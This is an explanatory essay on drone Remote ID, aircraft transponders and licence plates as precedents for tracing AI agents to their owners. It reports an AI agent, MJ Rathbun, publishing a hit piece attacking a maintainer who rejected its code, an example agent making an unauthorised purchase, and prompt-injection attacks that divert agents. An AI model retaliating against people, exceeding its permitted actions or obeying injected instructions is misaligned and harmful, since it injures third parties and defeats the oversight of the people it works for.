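# Drone Remote ID, aircraft transponders and licence plates as precedents for tracing AI agents to their owners

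## What makes a machine attributable, and how is that different from controlling it?

A licence plate lets a stranger find the owner of a car. If a driver hits a cyclist and leaves, a witness can give the plate number to the police, who can look up the owner in a vehicle registry. A machine or program is attributable if people can trace its actions to a person or organisation that answers for them. The plate makes the car attributable, but it doesn't let the witness or the police brake or steer it.

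Most aircraft have a transponder, a radio device that transmits a code belonging to that aircraft, and many drones must broadcast an identifier under Remote ID rules. Some researchers now want a similar identifier for AI agents, which are AI-based programs that take actions, such as making purchases or changing code, with little step-by-step direction. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), a Johns Hopkins professor and two staff members of the Center for AI Safety, compare the identifier they propose to a licence plate: it would mean little on its own, but a registry could connect it to a legal person. They worry that the victim of an untraceable agent has no recourse. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was eventually traced to OpenAI, but they expect harder cases, such as an operator who hides the evidence.

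It is difficult to establish how many agents are at work on the open internet. Hadfield and colleagues cite the network company Cloudflare for the figure that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. Cloudflare's report, *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), gives that figure and labels it agent traffic, but non-human traffic also includes the crawlers that collect pages for search engines and AI training. Agents that browse on a person's behalf are a far smaller group. In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) measured 9.8 million website visitors over 30 days and classed 0.2% as such agents and 44% as bots.

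Growth rates are still steep. The security firm HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose 7,851% in a year, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*. Its competitor DataDome put the rise in AI agent traffic at 41.5% for the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*. Both firms sell protection against bots. Packer does too, so Packer's low figure runs against commercial interest and deserves some weight. It may still be an undercount, because detection tools catch traffic that declares itself or matches a known pattern but miss agents that imitate human browsing, as Osmonbekov notes. Counts of website visitors also miss agents that work through programming interfaces, and the payments company Stripe attributes 70% of the commands that fetch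 data through its interface to agents. Agents probably make up a small but fast-growing share of traffic that nobody can measure properly, in part because so many of them carry no identifier to count them by.

### What stands behind an AI agent

A car is one object with one registered owner, but an AI agent has more parts and involves more parties. Its base is the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, which anyone who has the file can copy. The developer trains the model. Someone then adds software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The deployer is the company or person that runs the resulting agent or offers it to users. Each running copy, with its own task and memory, is an instance, and a deployer may run thousands at once. The principal is the person or organisation an instance acts for, usually the user who gave it the task.

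For tracing, the instance and its principal matter much more than the model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that instances of the same system can have different tools and behave differently depending on their instructions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Knowing that an agent ran on Claude therefore does little to identify its owner, much as knowing a car's make does little to identify its driver.

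*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, shows how responsibility can be spread across these parties. In its example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval before any purchase, the user could have withheld the power to buy, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others. The paper proposes that at least one human entity, whether an individual, a company or another legal body, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. An identifier would give the injured party somewhere to start, though it would not settle which entity is accountable.

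### Tracing, watching, stopping and steering

The word "control" tends to cover four distinct properties, one of which is attributability. The others are observability (someone can see what the machine does), interruptibility (someone can stop it) and steerability (someone can redirect it while it runs). Any of the four can exist without the other three.

Suppose a driver scrapes a parked van at night and the car's front plate falls off in the road. The car is attributable because the van's owner can have it traced from the plate, even though no one was watching the car and the plate doesn't let anyone stop or steer it.

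In a case from February 2026, outsiders could observe an AI agent but could not trace it to an owner and had little control over it. The agent, under the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a charting library maintained by volunteers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. Anyone could read the agent's submissions and comments on the code-sharing site GitHub. But Shambaugh wrote a few days later, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that nobody had claimed ownership and that there was "zero traceability" to whoever was behind it. He could not shut the agent down or give it orders. GitHub could have closed its account, but that would have removed one outlet and left the program running.

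A data-centre technician who cuts power to a server is an example of interruptibility alone. Every program on the server stops, including agents whose work the technician has never seen, whose principals the technician does not know, and which the technician could not have redirected. Steerability alone mostly arises in attacks. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page so that an agent reading the page treats them as commands. Staufer and colleagues record that security researchers found such weaknesses in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, in 2025. The attacker can divert an agent without knowing whose it is or seeing what else it does, but cannot switch it off.

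Attribution and control also depend on whose position one takes. Unlike Shambaugh, MJ Rathbun's operator could message the agent and shut it down, yet kept it running for six days after the attack was published, according to Shambaugh. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything it did. This reverses the case of the plated car, because somebody could stop and steer the agent but the person it harmed could not find out who. The operator later came forward, but only anonymously. Even a name would not have settled how the post came to be written. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote it without direction, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that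 a human was posing as an agent. Narrowing down these possibilities takes records of what the agent did and what it was told, which an identifier does not supply.

Commercial products show the same unevenness. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four ran autonomously without one. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once. Users of Comet and the similar Browser Use could not easily redirect a task after it started. Ten agents showed their user a detailed trace of their actions, but only seven published stable identifying details that a website could check. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents up to the end of 2025 and ran no tests, so a feature missing from their tables may exist in the product. Still, the gap between 20 and seven is wide, and it may be because companies have more commercial reason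 to offer a stop button, which serves their customers, than an identifier, which mostly serves strangers.

Shavit and colleagues argue that attributability may deter harm that nobody can prevent in advance. A criminal who could be found, for example, may be less willing to run an agent to defraud people. The paper treats the ability to switch an agent off as a separate practice and calls it a critical backstop. Deterrence works only on people who expect to be caught and care about it, and it doesn't stop harm already under way. Tracing can, however, lead indirectly to control. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a regulator receives reports of an agent running financial scams, uses its identifier to find the deployer, and asks the deployer to investigate or shut it down.

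### The five steps of a trace

Getting from a machine to a person who answers for it takes five steps.

1. The machine carries an identifier: a number, code or key that it shows to others and that points to a record. A car without plates fails here. So does an agent that presents itself to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, as six of the 30 agents in the index did.

2. Something binds the identifier to that one machine. For a plate this is little more than screws and the law. If a criminal clones the plate, putting a copy on a second car, the witness reads a genuine number and the police call on the wrong person. A missing plate leads nowhere; a cloned one leads to somebody innocent.

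3. A bystander can read the identifier, at the time and place of the harm and with the equipment to hand. Mud or darkness can defeat a plate. For agents the obstacle may be that victim and agent never meet: Shavit and colleagues give the case of agents that help a hacker develop an attack, whose eventual victims never had a chance to identify them.

4. A registry links the identifier to a person or organisation. The record has to exist, it has to be correct on the day in question, and whoever is investigating needs access to it. If a seller and a buyer fail to report the sale of a car, a perfectly legible plate leads to the previous owner.

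5. Someone can make that person answer. A court, regulator or insurer needs power over them, and they need to be within reach. An owner abroad under a false name defeats this step, and so does a company with no assets. An entry that led only to another piece of software would also leave the trace unfinished.

A trace succeeds only if all five steps succeed. If each step works 90% of the time once the earlier ones have worked, the trace succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Making one step perfect raises that only to 66%. If four steps work 90% of the time and the fifth works 20% of the time, the trace succeeds 13% of the time, and further spending on the other four can raise that to at most 20%.

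Those sums are valid only if failures are accidental. A person who wants to stay hidden will look for the easiest step to break and ignore the rest, so the average is a poor guide to how well a system works against them. One common method is spoofing, which means sending or showing a false identifier. A registry check usually exposes an invented number, because no record matches it. A number taken from someone else matches a real record, so the error may go unnoticed until the number's real owner complains.

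### Identification and authentication

Whether spoofing works depends on the difference between identification and authentication. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines identification as presenting an identifier so that a system can recognise an entity and tell it apart from others. Authentication is proof that the sender is entitled to that identifier. According to the *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, the claimant proves possession and control of something already bound to the account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Official usage sometimes blurs the two terms. One definition in NIST's *identification* entry refers to verifying the identity of a user, process or device, which is almost exactly how NIST defines authentication elsewhere.

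A licence plate identifies a vehicle without authenticating it, because its characters are public and a witness cannot tell a careful copy from the original. The internet has long had equivalents. Shirey describes an Identification Protocol that returns the name of the user behind a connection, and cautions that it offers no authentication and at best some extra information for audits.

Digital signatures are the usual way to add the missing proof. The sender signs each message with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. Copying the visible identifier is then not enough to impersonate the sender. An impostor needs the private key or an old signed message to resend. NIST notes that signatures alone do not protect against this kind of replay.

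One agent in the index, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests in this way. The signature lets a website confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it doesn't identify which OpenAI user was the principal. Identifying that user requires records and cooperation from OpenAI, the deployer.

Authentication does not require a public name. With a pseudonymous identifier, the public can't tell who it belongs to, but whoever holds the registry can link it to a person. Licence plates already work this way for most people who see them. If an agent's identifier also carried a signature, a website could check that it was genuine, while the principal's name stayed in the registry until someone with the authority to request it did so.

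## How does drone Remote ID work?

A drone is harder to trace than a car because its pilot may be several streets away and any number painted on it is usually too small to read from the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore requires most drones to broadcast an identifier by radio while they fly. In its explanation of the rule, the FAA (2021) compared Remote ID to a "digital license plate". The rule is part 89 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its operating requirements were still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code.

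### Which drones must broadcast

Under the FAA's Remote ID rule, if a drone has to be registered, its pilot must make sure it can be identified in flight. Owners must register almost every drone that flies outdoors in the US. The main exceptions are military drones and recreational drones that weigh 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less at take-off. Someone who uses a drone that light for paid photography must register it. Registration costs $5 and lasts three years, and the owner supplies a name, postal address, email address and telephone number.

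Pilots can comply in three ways. The simplest is to fly a drone with a built-in transmitter. Since September 2022, manufacturers have had to include one in nearly every drone they make for use in the US, although very light and home-built drones are exempt.

Owners of older or home-built drones can add a broadcast module, usually a separate transmitter with its own serial number. The pilot must then keep the drone in sight for the whole flight.

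A drone without Remote ID equipment may generally fly only inside an FAA-recognised identification area, such as a model-aircraft club's flying field. The drone and the pilot must stay within the boundary, and the pilot must keep the drone in sight. Only schools, colleges and community organisations that the FAA recognises can apply to set up an area, and each approval lasts four years. The FAA refused to let private landowners apply because "every backyard could be a potential site", which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

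Fixed areas also let observers know where to expect a broadcast. Outside these areas, a drone that isn't broadcasting stands out, and the FAA expects police to consider this when judging whether a drone is a threat. The missing broadcast is an imperfect clue, since light recreational drones don't have to broadcast anywhere.

### What the broadcast contains

The FAA regulation *Part 89—Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) specifies the minimum message that built-in equipment must broadcast and a shorter one for modules.

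| Element | Built-in equipment | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The drone's serial number, or a temporary session ID | The module's serial number |
| Drone's position and altitude | Yes | Yes |
| Drone's velocity | Yes | Yes |
| Control station's position and altitude | Yes | No; take-off point instead |
| Time mark | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency status | Yes | No |

The control station is the handset, phone or other device the pilot uses to fly the drone. The time mark records when the equipment took its position reading, and the emergency status can warn of problems such as a low battery or a lost radio link. The equipment must send the message at least once a second, from take-off until the pilot shuts the drone down. The FAA extended the broadcast beyond landing to give police more time to find the pilot.

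Horizontal positions must be accurate to within 100 feet, 95% of the time. Altitude must be accurate to within 15 feet for the control station and 150 feet for the drone. The FAA wanted the control station's altitude because a pilot may be flying from a roof, and an officer with only a map position would know which building to go to but not which level.

Modules are less informative because they work independently of the drone's other systems. A module can record where it took off, but it can't locate the pilot's handset without a connection to it, and it can't easily detect that the drone is in trouble. The FAA considers the take-off point a reasonable substitute for the handset's location, since a pilot who has to keep the drone in sight is likely to stay nearby. But if the pilot walks away during the flight, the module keeps broadcasting the take-off point. An app may not be able to tell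 whether the location it receives is the handset's or the take-off point. The FAA suggests that apps check for the emergency status, which only built-in equipment has to send.

### From a bystander's phone to an owner

A woman sees a drone hovering over her garden and opens a Remote ID app on her phone. The drone transmits on unlicensed frequencies, like those that Wi-Fi and Bluetooth use, so her phone can pick up the signal without an internet connection. The app shows the drone's serial number, height and speed, and marks the pilot's location on a map, two streets away.

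The woman can't use the serial number to look up the drone's owner herself, because the FAA does not let the public search its small-drone registry for owners. The FAA generally releases only a registrant's city, state, postal code and country, and the number of drones the person has registered. She can give the serial number to the police, and an officer with authorised access can have it matched to the owner's name and contact details. If the owner lent the drone to someone else, the officer still has to find out who was flying it.

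Anyone in range of the drone's broadcast can read the pilot's position. Many drone flyers objected to this during the public consultation, and some said people had threatened them with guns. They asked the FAA to encrypt the position so that only the authorities could read it. The FAA declined, arguing that the position links the drone directly to its operator and that bystanders or emergency responders may need to reach the pilot quickly. It noted that assault is already illegal and suggested that worried pilots fly from places with restricted access. A bystander can therefore find the pilot and talk to them without learning their name.

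Someone who finds a crashed drone might learn more about its owner than someone who only receives its broadcast. Owners must mark the FAA registration number on the outside of a small drone, and the broadcast does not include that number. The FAA's privacy policy allows it to identify an owner to a member of the public who supplies the registration number, but not routinely to someone who has only the serial number. The FAA also publishes names and street addresses from its older aircraft register, which some owners use to register their drones.

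### Serial numbers, registration numbers and session IDs

A commercial operator needs a separate registration number for each drone. A recreational flyer can use one number for all the drones they fly purely for recreation, and can list several serial numbers under it. A recreational flyer's registration number therefore identifies the owner rather than a particular drone.

The FAA had proposed ending this arrangement and requiring a separate registration for every drone, because without information about each aircraft it could be harder to match broadcasts to owners. Hobbyists replied that many of them owned dozens of model aircraft and rarely flew some of them. The Academy of Model Aeronautics estimated that the change would cost its members $8.1 million. The FAA dropped the proposal and decided that the existing system was good enough for Remote ID.

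The broadcast serial number normally identifies a particular drone, but if the drone uses a module, the number identifies the module. A commercial operator who moves a module to another drone must first remove the module's serial number from the old drone's registration. Recreational flyers have one registration for all their drones, so they can use one module on several drones. Police who receive the module's number can find the owner but may not be able to tell which of the owner's drones was flying. Knowing the owner is usually more useful for holding someone responsible.

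A serial number conceals the owner's name, but it stays the same from flight to flight. Anyone who records broadcasts over several weeks could work out that the same drone keeps visiting the same address, or map a delivery company's routes. A session ID, a temporary identifier broadcast in place of the serial number, is meant to prevent this. The FAA and police can match it to the serial number, but the public can't. Only drones with built-in Remote ID equipment may use one.

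Airlines for America, which represents US airlines, said that the extra privacy of session IDs could discourage safe flying. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted them for individuals only. It pointed out that the government could still track individuals, while companies would escape public scrutiny because nobody outside government could follow their drones from one flight to the next. The FAA allowed session IDs for everyone, reasoning that police could still trace an irresponsible pilot. But the 2021 rule left open who would issue the IDs. The original proposal had assigned that job to internet service companies, which the FAA had just removed from the system. The FAA promised to develop another method and consult the public on it.

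### Why the FAA chose a local broadcast

The original proposal would have required most drones to broadcast their information and also send it over the internet to private companies, which would have kept it for six months. People with access could have looked up a flight without a receiver near the drone. AT&T, Qualcomm and other supporters said a network could also offer better security, including proof of which device had sent a message.

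Most of the objections were practical. Many rural areas lack reliable mobile coverage, and flyers did not want to pay for data plans and subscriptions. Some commenters warned that an attack on the companies' servers could ground thousands of drones, including those in use by emergency services. In early 2020 the FAA convened a group of prospective service companies, which identified problems the agency admitted it had not foreseen, such as how to write technical specifications for drones that manufacturers had not yet designed. Some police agencies said they could rely on broadcasts for the time being.

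The FAA dropped the network requirement and added the option of a module. Its estimate of the rule's net cost over ten years fell from about $582 million to $227 million. European regulators had already taken a similar approach. The EU Aviation Safety Agency told the FAA that EU rules made broadcasting mandatory and network transmission optional.

The simpler system is less useful after the event. A broadcast reaches only receivers near the drone, and the rule does not require anyone to record it. The FAA considered requiring drones to store their own Remote ID data, but decided against it. If nobody records the broadcast during a flight, investigators may have no identifier to look up later. Private companies or police forces can set up receivers and keep records, but coverage then depends on who chooses to pay for the receivers.

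The FAA also barred most drones from transmitting ADS-B Out (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), which many conventional aircraft use to regularly send their identity and position to air traffic control and other aircraft. The FAA feared that large numbers of drones would saturate the frequencies and leave ground receivers unable to pick up aircraft with people on board. Drones that must transmit ADS-B Out because they fly under the same general rules as conventional aircraft do not need Remote ID as well.

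### How the number stays with the drone

The manufacturer assigns each drone or module a unique serial number in a standard format and files a declaration of compliance with the FAA. The declaration lists the manufacturer's contact details, the make and model, the serial numbers it covers, and the method used to meet the technical requirements. As a result, the serial number of an unregistered drone can still identify its manufacturer, which may or may not know who bought the drone.

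After submitting the declaration, manufacturers must arrange independent audits and allow FAA inspections. They must also report any defect that makes a drone non-compliant within 15 days of learning about it. If a manufacturer fails to comply, the FAA can withdraw its acceptance of the declaration. Owners could not then fly the affected drones outside recognised areas, so customers would be penalised as well as the manufacturer.

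The FAA does not regulate the import or sale of drones, and its manufacturing rules do not apply to people who modify a drone after it leaves the factory. A pilot who flies with disabled Remote ID equipment breaks the operating rules, but enforcement depends on someone catching the pilot.

Manufacturers must also make the equipment tamper-resistant. The chip company Qualcomm suggested that a secure drone should record any tampering or stop working. The FAA set no such standard, and gave anti-tamper stickers as an example of a measure that would add little weight or cost. A sticker may show an inspector that someone has opened the casing, but it won't do much to stop a determined owner from opening it.

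The required message also contains no proof that it came from the drone it identifies. The FAA prohibited encrypting the required elements because it wanted everyone nearby to be able to read them, and because managing encryption keys could require internet connections and special software. A digital signature would have left the message readable, but receivers would still have needed a way to get the right public keys. Airbus's drone-traffic unit asked for a minimum standard of authenticity, and the company AX Enterprize proposed a protocol for checking who had sent a message. The FAA decided that the rule could meet its aims without these additions. Remote ID therefore identifies a drone without authenticating it, as a licence plate does for a car, so someone with a suitable transmitter can broadcast another drone's serial number.

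### The duty to land

Built-in Remote ID equipment tests itself before take-off, and the drone must be unable to leave the ground unless it is broadcasting. If the equipment fails in the air, it must alert the pilot, who then has to land "as soon as practicable".

The FAA expects the pilot to choose a suitable place to land and avoid endangering people on the ground or other aircraft, so the landing need not be immediate. The FAA made no standing exception for emergency work, but it can authorise individual operators to keep flying. Losing the GPS signal does not normally trigger the duty to land, because the transmitter is still working. It might, for example, broadcast zeros in place of the missing coordinates, so that a receiver gets the serial number but no position.

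Some commenters worried that a fault in the Remote ID equipment could make a drone lose power in mid-air. The FAA replied that the automatic lock only prevents take-off and leaves the pilot in control once the drone is flying. Remote ID modules do not need a lock. They test themselves and report the result, and the pilot is responsible for keeping the drone on the ground if the test fails.

The duty to land applies to the pilot and gives nobody else control of the drone. Remote ID only broadcasts information outwards, and the FAA expects manufacturers to keep its equipment independent of the pilot's control link. A police officer who receives the message can go to the pilot's position and order them to land. If the pilot refuses, the officer may know exactly where the drone is and who owns it but cannot use Remote ID to bring it down. The duty is also unlikely to influence a pilot who has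 deliberately switched off the transmitter.

### From proposal to enforcement

The FAA published its proposal on 31 December 2019 and received about 53,000 comments. The final rule followed on 15 January 2021. Manufacturers had until 16 September 2022 to comply, and pilots until 16 September 2023. As the second deadline arrived, the FAA said in a statement quoted by Rupprecht Law that it might choose not to act against violations on or before 16 March 2024. After that date, pilots who broke the rule faced fines or suspension of their licences, according to Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*.

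Remote ID took more than four years to go from proposal to full enforcement, even though the FAA already had a drone registry and the transmitters used familiar radio technology. The FAA has since proposed a rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, which includes its own remote identification requirements, as Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule* explains.

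The UK introduced its own broadcast requirement in January 2026, starting with newer drones that carry a UK class mark, and plans to extend it to many older models in 2028. Unlike US drones, EU drones broadcast the operator's registration number as well as a serial number. Unifly, which makes drone-traffic software, urged the FAA to allow registration numbers too. The FAA rejected the idea because pilots would probably have to enter the number themselves, and could mistype it, leave it out or use someone else's. A serial number set at the factory avoids that risk, but it can be traced to an owner only if the owner has registered it.

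## How do aircraft registration and licence plates lead to an owner?

Aircraft transponders and licence plates, which both predate Remote ID, can lead from a machine to its registered owner, who may not be the person who was flying or driving. In the US, a stranger at home can often look up the owner of an aircraft flying overhead. Car owners are harder for a stranger to look up, but road law puts pressure on them to say who was driving.

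### Three identifiers on one aircraft

A US aeroplane has one number painted on the outside, another in its radio equipment and a third on a metal plate.

The painted number is the registration mark, or N-number, which is the letter N, for the US, followed by the registration number. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Registration Marking* requires operators to display it on the tail or the sides of the fuselage, in plain characters that contrast with the background. On most aeroplanes the characters must be at least 12 inches (30 cm) high. A person with normal eyesight can read these from about 200 metres, so the mark is more useful to someone at an airfield than to someone under a flight path.

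The number in the radio equipment is a 24-bit address, a string of 24 ones and zeros that the transponder transmits. *Registration of Aircraft Addresses with Mode S Transponders*, from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, puts the number of usable addresses at 16,777,214, since all zeros and all ones are not allowed. ICAO gives each country a block of addresses that start with the same bits. Every US address starts with 1010, which leaves 20 bits free and allows 1,048,576 addresses. The UK has 262,144 and Afghanistan 4,096. Aircraft-tracking software usually shows the address as six characters, in which A stands for 1010. Nlets' *Legacy Text Examples*, a guide to the network US police forces use to share records, gives A0065A as an example. Anyone who receives that address can tell that the aircraft is on the US register without looking it up.

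The FAA assigns an address to each registration number, according to its *Definitions Results*. The address is therefore tied more to the registration than to the aircraft. An aircraft that moves to another country's register needs a new address, even though ICAO calls the address invariable. Somebody then has to reprogram the transponder, and because technicians sometimes leave the wrong address in place, ICAO recommends a check after every such move.

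The metal plate is the most durable of the three identifiers. The manufacturer must attach a fireproof plate to each aircraft where the plate is likely to survive an accident. It shows the builder's name, the model and a serial number. Nobody may remove the plate without FAA approval, except during some maintenance work, and a mechanic who removes it may not fit it to a different aircraft. An owner can repaint the aircraft or get a new N-number, but the serial number stays the same.

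### What a transponder transmits

Older transponders identified an aircraft only to the controller handling it. *The Mode S Beacon Radar System* (Orlando, 1989) explains that a ground station swept a radio beam around the sky, and every transponder in the beam replied with either the aircraft's altitude or a code the pilot had entered, depending on what the station requested. There were only 4,096 codes, too few for many parts of the world, so different flights had to reuse them. When two aircraft were in nearly the same direction and at nearly the same distance from the station, their replies overlapped, and the controller could lose information about both until they moved apart.

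Mode S, the system that introduced the 24-bit address, solved this by letting the ground station question one aircraft at a time:

1. The station sends out a general call, and any Mode S transponder that it has not yet logged replies with its address.
2. The station adds the aircraft to its list and instructs the transponder to ignore further general calls.
3. From then on, the station puts the aircraft's address in each question. Only that transponder replies, and the basic reply contains its address and altitude.

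The station calculates the aircraft's position from the direction and timing of the reply. If the transponder receives no query addressed to it for about 18 seconds, it starts responding to general calls again, so another station can find it. It also transmits its address automatically about once a second, which allows collision-avoidance equipment on other aircraft to detect it.

ADS-B Out adds much more information to these unprompted transmissions. The aircraft determines its position, normally by satellite navigation, and broadcasts it to anyone in range. Since 1 January 2020, aircraft have needed ADS-B Out to fly in specified parts of US airspace, according to the Federal Register (2023). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements* lists 19 elements that the broadcast must contain, including latitude and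 longitude, altitude, velocity, the aircraft's length and width, its 24-bit address, any emergency, and the name the flight uses with air traffic control, such as an airline's flight number. The aircraft must send its position at least once a second while flying or taxiing, and at least every five seconds while stationary at an airport.

Like Remote ID, an aircraft's transponder broadcast includes neither the owner's name nor a digital signature. But it has a far longer range, and many more people receive it.

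### From a signal to a name

Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi Tracks Planes With ADS-B Receiver* describes a hobbyist who built a receiver for about $60 and kept it in the attic, where it picked up aircraft at least 85 nautical miles (157 km) away. That range is fairly typical. Raspberry Pi's *Pi Sky flight tracking dashboard* gives a range of roughly 100 to 250 km, depending on the antenna, the terrain and the aircraft's altitude.

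Enthusiasts, academics and supporting institutions run most of the more than 7,000 receivers registered with the OpenSky Network, which collects aircraft signals for research. *OpenSky Report 2025* (2025) puts the network's archive at more than 40 trillion Mode S replies. An investigator can therefore look up a flight long after it has landed, whereas a drone's broadcast is lost unless somebody nearby recorded it. The archive still has gaps, and most receivers added since 2018 have only improved low-altitude reception in places the network already covered, such as Europe and the US.

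Anyone who has a US aircraft's transponder address can find its registered owner with a single search. The FAA's *Releasable Aircraft Database Download* lets anyone copy the entire register, which the agency refreshes every night. In November 2012 the FAA added the transponder address to the file, in the same six-character form that tracking software uses. Private owners can ask the agency to withhold their names and addresses from its public website.

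The register is open mainly for reasons of safety, security and commerce. The FAA's *About Aircraft Records* defends public access on these grounds, even though about 59% of the records concern individuals. Buyers and banks need to know who owns an aircraft and whether a lender has a claim on it before they buy or lend. People can also use the register to look up a noisy aeroplane.

Aircraft from other countries may be traceable too, because enthusiasts compile their own lists. *Analyzing Privacy Breaches in the Aircraft Communications Addressing and Reporting System (ACARS)* (2017), a study of aircraft radio messages, combined the FAA's 320,777 records with two such databases. One had 147,084 entries, and the other had 116,338 and came from a researcher who spent 18 months gathering details of every aircraft visible on a public tracking site.

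A 2015 case from Baltimore shows how quickly someone can trace a plane to its registered owner. After riots over the death of Freddie Gray in police custody, a resident noticed a light plane circling the city for several nights and asked on Twitter who was flying it. Seven minutes later, a follower posted the plane's flight path and its registered owner, NG Research of Bristow, Virginia, according to EURweb's *We're Watching You* (2015). *Mysterious Planes Over Baltimore Spark Surveillance Suspicions* (Stanley, 2015) describes the follower, Pete Cimbolic, as an aviation buff and former employee of the American Civil Liberties Union. He had no official access and used a flight-tracking site while the plane was still in the air.

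The name did little to identify who was behind the flights. Public records revealed little about NG Research, and reporters could not reach it, according to *Surveillance planes spotted in the sky for days after West Baltimore rioting*, a Washington Post article reprinted by IBW21. Cimbolic guessed that it belonged to the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, which denied any connection. A month later, *FBI behind mysterious surveillance aircraft over U.S. cities* (Gillum, Sullivan and Tucker, 2015) reported that the FBI had been helping Baltimore's police from the air and that the bureau registered its surveillance planes to fictitious companies. An amateur had found the registered owner in seven minutes, but it took weeks of reporting to explain who was behind the flights.

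Police officers can search a copy of the register by registration number, serial number or owner's name, according to Nlets' *General Information*. The copy updates once each working day, so an officer who searches soon after a sale may still see the previous owner.

### Why pilots accept being traceable

The public's ability to trace an aircraft to its owner is a by-product of the transponder, which engineers developed for other purposes. AEA, a trade association for the aircraft electronics industry, traces the transponder to the Second World War, when armed forces used it to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The 24-bit address came later, to help air traffic controllers. *Mode S Beacon System* (Orlando and Drouilhet, 1983), a design report for the FAA, gives two main advantages of addressing each aircraft separately. A ground station could query only the aircraft it was responsible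 for, and it could space out the replies so that they did not overlap. Controllers could also send messages to a particular aircraft.

The designers of Mode S also let aircraft owners switch gradually. They expected about 200,000 aircraft to have older transponders when Mode S arrived, so they kept the same radio frequencies and made the old and new equipment work together.

Pilots have a strong reason to transmit the right address, because a wrong one may endanger their own aircraft. Collision-avoidance equipment assumes that every aircraft has a different address, and ICAO warns that a wrong or duplicated one can seriously degrade the equipment or even disable it. ICAO has told governments of cases in which several aircraft reported identical addresses, and proposed that registries assign the address as part of registration. Drivers have no similar safety reason to display the right licence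 plate, since using somebody else's doesn't make them more likely to crash.

The safety benefit of transponders probably explains much of why they were better received than Remote ID. Drone pilots had to pay for a broadcast that revealed where they were standing and did little to protect their drones. Even so, the US had to make ADS-B Out compulsory in much of its busiest airspace, and some aircraft owners would clearly prefer not to have their names attached to their flights.

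### From names to numbers on cars

Licence plates, by contrast, were for identification from the beginning. Ott writes on the History Channel's website that calls for vehicle registration grew along with public interest in who was driving. City park authorities were among the first to act, because their well-kept roads attracted motorists. Boston's park commission issued a permit in 1898, and Philadelphia's handed out leather tags in 1900.

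France had started earlier, with carriages. Transportation History's *1893* (2019) recounts that residents of Lyon already needed a numbered plate to take a carriage into the city's main park, and that a Paris police ordinance of 1893 extended that kind of rule to motor vehicles. Germany followed in 1896. The Paris plate had to show the owner's name and address as well as a number, according to HistoryNet, and the owner was never allowed to hide it. A bystander who could read the plate could therefore identify the owner without a registry.

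In April 1901 New York became the first US state to require vehicle registration, and owners made their own plates with their initials on them, according to the Delaware DMV. A year later there were 1,566 licences, and too many motorists had the same initials. In May 1903 the state passed a new law assigning each owner a number, as Time describes. New Yorkers still had to provide their own plates until 1910. Massachusetts began issuing plates in 1903, and by 1918 all 48 states did so.

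Britain introduced registration numbers with the Motor Car Act 1903. The same Act raised the speed limit from 12 to 20 miles per hour, according to The Irish Times' *Past Imperfect*.

Switching to assigned numbers prevented duplicates but took the owner's name off the vehicle, so a witness needed whoever kept the register to identify the owner. Labels that owners choose for themselves can still be duplicated. The AI agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh called itself MJ Rathbun, and nothing prevented another agent from using that name.

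### Why a car has two identifiers

A witness has to be able to read a licence plate from a distance, often on a moving car, so the plate has to be large and on the outside. It can get damaged or stolen there, so it has to be replaceable. In many places a car also gets a new plate when it changes owners or moves to another state.

The vehicle identification number, or VIN, stays with the car. It has 17 characters. The first three identify the manufacturer, and the last few are a serial number. Manufacturers stamp the VIN into the body or chassis and usually repeat it on a small plate behind the windscreen, where it is hard for a witness to read as the car drives away. Mechanics use it to check whether a recall applies, and buyers use it to check whether someone has reported the car stolen or still owes money on it.

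The registry records the plate and the VIN together, so a police officer who stops a car can look up the plate and compare the VIN in the record with the one on the car. If they differ, the plate probably belongs to another car. Someone has to be at the car to make this check, so it cannot be done from a camera's photograph of a cloned plate.

Aircraft similarly have a replaceable N-number and a permanent serial number. With drones, by contrast, the number that observers can pick up from a distance is normally the permanent one from the factory.

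### From the owner to the driver

A licence plate leads to the person who registered the car, who may not have been driving when an accident happened. In Britain, section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, *Duty of driver to stop, report accident and give information or documents*, places the initial duty on the driver when an accident injures someone else or damages their property. The plate becomes important when the driver does not stop, or when only a camera recorded the accident.

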